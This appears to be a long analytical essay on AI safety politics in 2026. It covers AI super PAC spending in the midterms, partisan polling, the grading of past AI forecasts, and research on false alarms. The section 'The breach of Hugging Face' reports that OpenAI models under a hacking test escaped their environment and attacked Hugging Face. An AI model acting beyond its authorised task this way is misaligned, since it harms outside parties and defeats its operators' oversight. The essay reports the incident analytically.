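The same disagreement over regulation produced two rival networks of super PACs, funds that can spend unlimited money on elections but cannot give any to candidates. Leading the Future, which Brockman and Andreessen support and which is behind Build American AI, wants light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

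Both networks tried to avoid belonging to a party. Each has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Public First was founded by Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. The networks' advertisements didn't always mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one from Leading the Future's Republican arm that called a House candidate, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior" and referred to technology only as a way to "defeat China".

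Totals for AI-related political money depend on what is counted. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups by September 2026. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the super PACs' spending on House and Senate races at $79 million. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), though July filings showed $75 million for the main fund.

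On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit in February. Sledge (2026) says in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company has barred the group from spending that money on elections. Amodei's personal gift of $1 million, and more than $2 million from five other employees, had no such restriction. At the end of June, Public First's three super PACs had a combined $1.8 million left, compared with $31 million for Leading the Future.

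The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million attacking Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Fortune (2026) puts the total from all pro-safety super PACs at $19 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

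| Race | Main AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12, Democratic primary | Public First for Bores, about $15M; Leading the Future against, $8.1M | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R), $4.8M | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1, House | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary, $509,000; Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group, against her in the general election, $612,000 | Buckhout lost |
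| Alabama 2, House | Public First for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary, $960,000 | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8, House | Public First against Gabe Evans (R), $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary, $263,000 | Ricketts won |

Most of the smaller sums come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), which gives a lower figure of $4.1 million for South Carolina. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either camp in the closest races lost. The networks' overall win rates are higher but mean little, because Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Safe seats can greatly raise a win rate, as they did for a cryptocurrency fund on which Leading the Future modelled itself. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*,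 found that the fund won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

These results are poor evidence of what voters think about AI safety. Democrats won control of Congress, so Republicans in close races tended to lose regardless of who paid for their advertising. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger about data centres contributed, and Graham's opponent did call her "Data Center Darline", but Graham's defeat doesn't show whether voters think AI could escape human control.

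The spending may matter more for how politicians see the experts. Until 2025 AI safety experts mostly offered advice, and a politician who ignored it risked nothing. Now some of their allies can spend millions to support or defeat a member of Congress. That gives the cause more power, but it also gives the members they oppose a personal reason to distrust anyone who makes similar arguments. Public First's two-party design helps a little, but its best-known fight was for a Democrat, and one of its few clear wins in November was the defeat of a Republican incumbent.

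Some groups used the campaign to make AI more partisan. In Kansas, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement promoting AI and warning that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican senator the group supported lost his seat, though it had spent only $81,000.

### Voters who mostly agree

American voters are less divided by party over AI than they were over climate change. In a Pew survey from June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a Gallup survey that spring, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans and independents wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. That nine-point gap compares with a 52-point gap between the parties on global warming in 2015.

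A September 2026 Politico poll, which Forlini cites, found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. That total could hide a partisan split. If 45% of adults lean Republican, for example, the total would be about 63% if 42% of Republicans and 80% of everyone else saw that risk. The earlier polls make such a split less likely, but both asked about AI in general and came before the administration's campaign.

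Opposition to AI has also produced unusual allies. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Biden's former domestic policy adviser, both signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely and the public supports it. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, has called for a halt to building new data centres. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a Senate bill in September 2025 that would make developers submit advanced models to federal testing. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill.

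These people do not all believe the same warnings. Some senators opposed the freeze to protect children or musicians, or because they dislike Washington overruling their states. In the Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, mainly because of its effects on the environment and quality of life. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the midterms, but someone who votes against a data centre because of its noise may have no opinion about extinction. AI safety experts can find partners in both parties this way, but they would be mistaken to assume that all of these partners believe their warnings.

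Agreement may not last either. Guber argues that support for environmental protection was always more widespread than strong, and that it split along party lines once the costs became clear and public attention moved on. AI regulation has cost voters almost nothing so far. Polls haven't shown whether they would still support it if a law delayed a popular medical system or sent share prices down.

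### Whether the coding reaches officials, voters or both

For now, officials who serve the president seem the most likely to see AI safety as one party's cause. This view seems weaker in Congress and the states, and is hard to detect among voters. Politicians feel more pressure than voters do to side with their party, because they can lose their jobs if they don't. Van Boven and colleagues interviewed four former members of Congress about climate policy, including Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who had dismissed climate change in the 1990s mostly because Al Gore believed in it. Inglis later changed his mind, proposed a carbon tax and lost his 2010 primary by a wide margin.

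Inglis also described a talk he gave to fellow Republicans in Utah. Nobody asked a question, because they feared a loud critic in the room, but several told him privately that something had to be done. Mickey Edwards, another of the former members, told the researchers that politicians dread being outliers. If Republican officials are just as reluctant to speak publicly about AI, their public statements understate how many of them take the danger seriously. Experts would then learn more from private meetings than from hearings, and a respected Republican who spoke first could make it easier for others to speak.

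The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, to drop a bill requiring transparency from AI developers. He refused, campaigned against money from AI super PACs and won his state Senate race, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). One race in one state is thin evidence, but it shows that defying the administration on AI doesn't always end a Republican's career the way defying the party on climate ended Inglis's.

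Forlini observes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the attacks on effective altruism began, but the attacks probably did not cause much of that growth. In the same weeks, the heads of two leading AI companies called for a slowdown and Jacob Coxon's resignation was in the news. Either could have alarmed more people than a slogan about a movement that few Americans can identify. It is safer to conclude that the attacks failed to reassure the public than that they backfired. Republican staff members, unlike most Americans, know what effective altruism is, and they now also know that meeting its members could embarrass their employer.

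The climate research gives two reasons to expect the divide to widen. On climate, leaders' messages came before changes in voters' opinions, so voters may not have caught up with the administration on AI yet. Democrats will also run Congress from January 2027, and their committee chairs are likely to become the most visible advocates of AI regulation. Merkley and Stecula found that cues of this kind made Republicans more sceptical about climate change. But Republican politicians disagree openly about AI, and a voter who hears Bannon and Hawley on one side and Sacks on the other has no single party line to follow. That disagreement probably protects the experts' standing with conservatives more than anything the experts have done.

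### Effects outside the United States

American party politics has also changed how other governments talk about AI. On 11 February 2025 Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

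Many observers read the British name change as a gesture to Washington. The government said it wanted to concentrate on crime and national security, which were already a large part of the institute's work. The institute kept testing whether models could help build weapons or escape human control. The new name may even have helped experts worried about catastrophe, since conservatives in both countries readily accept security as a job for government. Researchers who study discrimination by AI systems lost more, because the institute dropped their subject when it changed its name.

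International agreements have suffered more. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States would "totally reject" international bodies' attempts to control AI. A year later Trump quickly dismissed the idea of an international slowdown. AI safety's association with Democrats explains only part of this. Republicans distrusted international institutions long before that association formed, and the administration also fears losing ground to China and unsettling a stock market that depends on AI companies. An AI safety expert with no connection to either party would have met much of the same resistance.

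The administration's opinion of the experts can affect officials in other countries even if they do not share it. A European minister may believe every warning and still see little point in negotiating limits that the country with the leading AI companies has promised to refuse.

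## Warnings and forecasts checked against what happened

Officials who attack AI safety experts' politics have also attacked their forecasts. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," David Sacks wrote in August 2025. A year later, *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, held an old mistake by Geoffrey Hinton against people who warn about AI. If the experts keep getting things wrong, policymakers have a good reason to listen to them less, regardless of who pays the experts.

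Whether a warning has failed depends on exactly what it claimed. A forecast with a date can be checked when the date arrives. A warning about what will happen unless someone acts becomes very hard to test once someone does act. A warning with no date can never be proved wrong, even though it may come true, so an expert can make it without risk, but it isn't very useful to policymakers. It also matters whether a forecast is about what AI will be able to do or about the harm it will cause, because an AI system may have an ability for years before it hurts anyone.

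| Warning or forecast | Capability or harm | Kind | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will outperform radiologists by 2021 (2016) | Capability | Dated | Wrong |
| People could misuse GPT-2 (2019) | Harm | Undated | Little misuse found |
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Harm | Undated | Untested |
| AI could help amateurs make bioweapons by mid-2026 (2023) | Capability | Dated, and conditional on inaction | Partly right; no known attack |
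| Deepfakes will disrupt the 2024 elections | Harm | Dated | Mostly wrong |
| AI will write 90% of code by September 2025 (March 2025) | Capability | Dated | Wrong |
| AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs by 2030 (May 2025) | Harm | Not yet due | No large effect so far |
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | Both | Mostly not yet due | Somewhat slow in 2025, faster since |
| AI agents will escape their operators' control | Both | Undated | Happened once, with limited damage |

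Critics chose many of these examples because the predictions turned out wrong, so the table cannot be used to judge how accurate the experts are in general. Several forecasts came from company executives or others who did not work mainly on AI safety, a distinction policymakers rarely make.

### Warnings about misuse

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a passable news story, but withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", including fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and released larger versions in stages. When it released the full model that November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Newspapers had reported that GPT-2 might be too dangerous to release, and critics have repeated that phrase ever since.

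OpenAI gave no date when it warned that GPT-2 could help spammers, so its forecast did not strictly fail, but it overestimated how much the model would help them. Machine-written spam and fake news sites became common a few years later, with much stronger models. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark both worked on GPT-2 before they co-founded Anthropic, so anyone who thinks Anthropic exaggerates what its models can do can cite GPT-2 as a precedent.

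The pause letter of March 2023 is harder to grade because it made no forecast that could fail. In it, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No company did, so the letter failed as a policy proposal. Its best-known passage on danger consists of questions, such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", and gives no date for anything. Critics still sometimes treat the uneventful six months that followed as a refutation.

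Warnings about AI misinformation in the 2024 elections could be checked once the votes were held. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation, including the AI-generated kind, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The same month, thousands of New Hampshire Democrats received calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. But Meta later reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its services during the year's major elections. Meta had an interest in a low figure, but the Alan Turing Institute also found only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content across the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no sign that they had changed a result.

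People who gave those warnings can reply that preparation helped. American regulators banned AI voices in unsolicited calls within weeks of the New Hampshire incident, and technology companies agreed on joint measures against election deepfakes. These measures may explain some of the calm but can hardly explain all of it, since free tools for making fakes stayed available throughout. Most of the warnings came from officials, journalists and researchers who study present harms, while AI safety experts had generally worried more about other things. But a legislator who attended hearings on deepfakes probably remembers only that somebody warned about AI and elections.

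Amodei told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that, without suitable safeguards, there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" for people who lacked the skills to mount a biological attack. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would give such help to people with basic scientific training. OpenAI took the same precaution with an AI agent two months later. The capability forecast was roughly on time, if one accepts the companies' own tests.

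There has been no known mass-casualty attack with AI's help. Amodei's forecast was conditional, and it doesn't predict one now that the safeguards exist. Sceptics find such warnings unsatisfying because the absence of attacks fits equally well with the view that the safeguards worked and the view that terrorists were never going to use a chatbot.

### Forecasts about coding and jobs

In 2016 Hinton told a conference that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would outperform them within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals use AI to help read scans and still employ radiologists. Hinton has admitted he was wrong, and Bolt's article presents radiology as a case of AI raising productivity without eliminating jobs.

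Hinton's mistaken 2016 forecast about radiologists is a fair reason to discount his views on employment. He understood the technology far better than he understood hospitals, where radiologists do much more than read scans. The forecast is a weaker reason to discount the warnings about losing control of AI that he began making in 2023, because those don't depend on how hospitals divide up their work. He was also speaking as an enthusiast in 2016, so his mistake didn't come from a habit of raising alarms.

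Amodei has made similar mistakes about timing. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. That October he said the 90 percent figure was already true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers, but he had not limited the forecast to those companies. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous scorecard, marks the forecast as missed.

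Of the five predictions AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, only the one that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. But the ledger selects the "loudest" predictions, so this record may not be typical of forecasters. The four failures were Hinton's and Amodei's predictions, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. All four set too early a date for what AI would be able to do, and none was about a catastrophe.

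In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Employment had shown no large effect by October 2026, but the forecast runs until May 2030, so it is too early to call it wrong. The range protects Amodei, because mass unemployment at any point from 2026 to 2030 would make him right.

### *AI 2027* and its authors' changing dates

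Critics have used *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) more than any other forecast. *AI 2027* describes, nearly month by month, how AI systems could take over AI research during 2027 and become far more intelligent than people by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, the leading company slows down and people stay in charge; in the other, the company races ahead and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a small forecasting nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, already had a reputation for good forecasts. In a 2021 essay, he had anticipated American export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs.

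In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first year of AI 2027, a scenario they co-wrote, with what happened. They had predicted that by mid-2025 AI would solve 85% of the problems on a standard test of software repair, but the best result was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Overall, they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed, so a year of the scenario took about 18 months. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to 75%.

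The forecasters graded their own work, which is not ideal, but they were fairly strict. Another way of averaging the same results would have given 75% or 84% in February, and they explained why they preferred the lower figure. They also admitted that a graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress on long coding tasks matched the curve they had meant to publish, but was only two-thirds as fast as the published one.

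By early 2026 several newspapers were reporting that Kokotajlo had retreated from his forecast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Inc, a business magazine, ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that these and other articles had confused two different statistics.

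Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years. The most likely single year (the mode) is 2027, but the median is 2029, the year in which the cumulative chance passes 50%. If someone reports this as "expert predicts 2027" and the event hasn't happened when 2028 arrives, the expert will seem to have failed, even though the forecast gave a 70% chance of that outcome.

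Journalists made this mistake and then added another. They compared Kokotajlo's old mode, 2027, with later dates from a new computer model, and so exaggerated how far he had moved. The model's website also displayed Eli Lifland's assumptions by default, so they credited Kokotajlo with a colleague's more cautious forecast. Inc's headline had the event wrong as well, since the scenario puts human extinction in 2030, and only in one of its endings. The medians that AI Futures Project published for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines roughly as AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, show a smaller retreat:

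| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

*AI 2027* could have avoided most of this trouble with a different title, though it would have attracted somewhat less attention. None of its writers thought AGI was more likely than not by 2027. At the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander told readers to think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario" and said one reason for keeping the date was that "it would be annoying to change". *AI 2027* added a prominent note about the difference between mode and median only in November 2025, seven months after publication.

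### The verdict of August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The company's leaders had encouraged people to expect a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and many were disappointed. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, recalls that Altman began the year confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but by August was saying the term was not useful.

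Two days after the launch, Sacks published the post that declared the doomers wrong. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced it in full and endorsed it. Sacks argued that the doomers had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave the rest behind, but that the leading models scored about the same, kept overtaking one another and were developing different strengths. He concluded that forecasts of apocalyptic job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself". He also wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", a caveat that got less attention. Sriram Krishnan, his White House colleague, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", without a similar caveat.

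Sacks was partly right. Several companies were competing closely, and the year's progress also led some safety researchers to think AGI was less likely to arrive by 2028. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how to keep AI under control, lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. Kokotajlo and Lifland also pushed their dates back that summer.

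The evidence did not prove any of the forecasts wrong. In *AI 2027*, rapid self-improvement starts in 2027, so close competition in 2025 did not test that forecast. Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance of automated AI research by 2033 only from 50% to 45%. GPT-5 was also not below trend on one widely used measure, the time horizon estimated by the nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR (2025) thought that capabilities might recently have been advancing faster than the long-term trend.

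Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* made this argument within days, and predicted that policymakers would relax because of a badly chosen product name. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.) At least one official, Sacks, had not changed his mind by January, when Fortune (2026) reported that he regarded pessimism about AI as a threat to America's lead over China.

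### What happened next

Greenblatt had expected time horizons to double about every 170 days, which would have taken them from GPT-5's level to about seven hours by May 2026. That month METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so models were apparently becoming too capable for the test.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders overestimated it, and Todd suggests that anyone who took their six-month forecasts to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

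The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September, the score was 94%.

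Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers service, and had been accused of hype for an article he wrote in early 2025, so he had a stake in this result. His comparison also uses forecasts he made or took part in. Still, the scores and revenues are public, and they differed from the forecasts by wide margins. He found much less to report on harm. He agrees that AI has had no large effect on employment or economic output, as he and most other forecasters had expected. The experts' forecasts of capability have therefore held up better than critics claimed in 2025, while most of their forecasts of serious harm remain untested.

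Kokotajlo and his colleagues also reversed direction. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AGI, as they define it, will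 arrive before 2028.

This is impressive but also awkward, because three months earlier the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. Lifland and colleagues could not settle on an explanation of what went wrong. METR's estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. The forecasters also want governments to slow AI development, and a short timeline strengthens their case.

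A policymaker who followed only the headlines would think the same people predicted 2027, took it back, and then predicted 2027 again. Good forecasters do change their numbers when the evidence changes, and all of these dates were within the range they had considered possible. But they have also made forecasts for different milestones (a superhuman coder, an automated coder, a superhuman AI researcher and an AI that dominates top experts), so few congressional aides could work out which forecast replaced which.

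### The breach of Hugging Face

The closest match between an old warning and an actual event came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that the models hacked the systems around the test, got out, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before knowing where it had come from.

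Safety researchers had warned for years that an AI system might pursue a task in ways its operators never intended, including by breaking out of a restricted environment. Sceptics often called this science fiction. Sacks was milder in 2025, saying that models were "still at zero" on setting their own goals and needed constant prompting and checking. He may still be right about goals, since OpenAI had told the models to hack something. But nobody had told them to hack Hugging Face, so a model can do serious unauthorised things even without goals of its own.

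Booth reports that observers consider this the first real case of AI escaping control, and that the immediate damage was limited. The breach happened during a test and engineers could contain it, whereas the experts most fear a permanent loss of control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), concluded that current systems could not cause such a loss. The breach therefore supports the first step of the argument, that capable models will sometimes act outside their operators' intentions. It does not show that people will be unable to stop a more capable model. OpenAI was also testing hacking ability at the time, so the models were unusually well placed to cause this kind of trouble.

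### Why a 10% warning is so hard to test

Many experts express the danger from AI as a probability. Axios lists 10–20% from Hinton, 10–25% from Amodei, about 20% from Musk and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Forecasters usually grade such numbers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst.

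Suppose each of these people had been speaking about a particular ten-year period:

| Probability given | Score if no catastrophe happens | Score if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 99.99% | 0.9998 | Almost 0 |

If an expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years and none happens, the forecast gets a Brier score (squared error) of 0.01, nearly as good as the 0 for someone who ruled the danger out. A quiet decade would refute a forecast of 99.99%, but it doesn't refute the expert's warning, which gave that outcome a 90% chance.

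Experts who estimate the risk of a catastrophe can't claim later events as proof that they were right. Imagine a policymaker who thinks the risk over a decade is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. A quiet decade is 1.1 times as probable if the risk is 1% (0.99 divided by 0.90), so the policymaker should move from 50% to about 52% in favour of the lower figure. It would take 32 quiet decades to reach odds of 20 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the higher figure by 10 to 1, but if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to revise their estimate. Hinton told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "really just making a wild guess", and later events are unlikely to show whose guess was best. Most of the published figures don't specify a period.

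Forecasts about the near future can be scored, and some score badly. Todd gave the mathematics breakthrough a 7% chance, which scores 0.86. The AI Futures Project's model gave the speed-up in AI research less than a 4% chance, which scores at least 0.92 if METR's estimate is right. Both forecasts came from people who worry about AI, and both were far off because they expected too little progress. Policymakers can use such scores to help judge how well an expert understands the technology. It is unclear whether skill at these forecasts carries over to forecasting catastrophe, since nobody has had any practice at that.

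## What false alarms do to trust in later warnings

If experts issued a warning every time the risk of a disaster was 10%, about nine in ten warnings would be false alarms, even if the experts had judged every risk correctly. People who have heard many false alarms may stop responding to warnings, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Most research on it concerns storms, because forecasters issue many storm warnings and soon find out which were right.

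Engineers who worked on radar in the 1950s developed signal detection theory to describe decisions of this kind. It distinguishes four outcomes:

| | Disaster happens | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hit | False alarm |
| No warning | Miss | All clear |

About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), and forecasters warn of about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes. Forecasters can reduce the share of false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but then they miss more storms. American forecasters have moved in that direction since 2012, issuing fewer false alarms but also detecting fewer tornadoes and giving shorter notice. False alarms also take up people's time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under tornado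 warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that yearly total at $2.7 billion.

An expert's warnings can be informative even if nearly all of them are false alarms. Suppose a danger is present on one occasion in 1,000, and an expert warns on 90% of the dangerous occasions and 10% of the safe ones. About 99% of the warnings will be false, but each one raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to about 0.9%, because the expert is nine times as likely to warn when the danger is present as when it is absent. A listener who only counts false alarms would ignore these useful warnings.

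### When a warning is worth acting on

Whether 0.9% is high enough to act on depends on how much protection costs relative to the loss it prevents. Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, and the probability of the disaster is p. Going without protection loses pL on average, so protection is worthwhile when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. This is known as the cost–loss rule.

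LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, built a computer game around this rule. Students played a road maintenance manager deciding each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and a frost on unsalted roads brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting paid when the chance of frost was at least 20%. A program gave advice over 60 nights, 18 of them freezing. LeClerc set it to recommend salting at a different probability of frost for each group.

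| Program advises salting at | Warnings | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Frosts missed | Cost of always obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | $70,000 |

The cheapest setting gave false alarms nearly two-thirds of the time, and the setting with the fewest false alarms was the most expensive.

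False alarms outnumber correct warnings by far more when disasters are rarer. If protection costs a thousandth of the loss, acting is worthwhile at a probability of 0.1%, and about 999 of every 1,000 warnings issued at that threshold will be false. Warnings issued at higher probabilities will come true more often, but a sound policy for rare disasters will still look much like one that raises needless alarms.

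The rule assumes that protection works. If it might not, a measure's cost should be weighed against how much it reduces the risk. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. A testing programme that costs $1 billion is worth having if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by a thousandth of a percentage point. A slowdown that costs $1 trillion has to cut it by one percentage point. The same warning can therefore justify the tests without justifying the slowdown.

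People also disagree about the size of the loss. A longtermist counts future generations, so their threshold is close to zero. A finance minister who counts only the current population will therefore regard many longtermist warnings as false alarms, even though both are applying the rule correctly.

If each false alarm makes people less likely to respond to the next warning, experts should wait for a higher probability than C/L before they issue a warning. How much higher depends on the size of this cry-wolf effect.

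### Laboratory experiments

In the best-known early work, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock that they could take steps to avoid, and measured their fear and protective behaviour. In one version the warning came in three stages over three minutes, and most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first stage began. Breznitz found fairly strong and reliable false alarm effects, but fear and protective behaviour did not always change together. A person may therefore feel calmer after a false alarm and still take precautions next time.

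Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, interrupted 138 students' work on a task with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same proportion of alarms as were genuine and ignored the rest. This response is natural but not good, because if all the alarms sound the same and answering is worthwhile when 25% are genuine, the students should answer every alarm.

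In LeClerc's salting game, false alarms made less difference than one might expect. The 354 players whose results he analysed rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6. Among those who received only advice, trust averaged 2.3 at the setting with the most false alarms and 2.6 at the setting with the fewest. Moving from the 20% to the 30% setting had no significant effect on trust, obedience or the quality of decisions. However, the false alarm ratio only varied between 53% and 68%, and a wider range might have produced a larger effect.

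Telling players the probability of frost helped more. At the 20% setting, players who saw only the advice made choices that matched it 11% more often than players who received no advice. Players who also saw the probability matched the advice 20% more often than those who received none, and they made better decisions. Their trust was also higher, though that difference could be due to chance. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) concluded in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* that forecasters would do better to state probabilities than to issue slightly fewer warnings.

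Two other results from LeClerc's dissertation are less encouraging for AI safety experts. Players who began with a run of poor forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. In an earlier version of the game, when the chance of frost was between about 17% and 23%, players shown the probability chose to salt less often than players shown only a temperature, even though salting was the right choice. A minister may likewise believe an expert who says "10%" and conclude from that number that there is no need to act.

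### Tornadoes and hurricanes

The strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory comes from tornado casualties. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false alarm ratios. After allowing for how strong and frequent the tornadoes were and how much notice people had, Simmons and Sutter estimated that a tornado would kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. They had no data on how people responded to warnings, so it is an inference that more people died because they had stopped heeding them.

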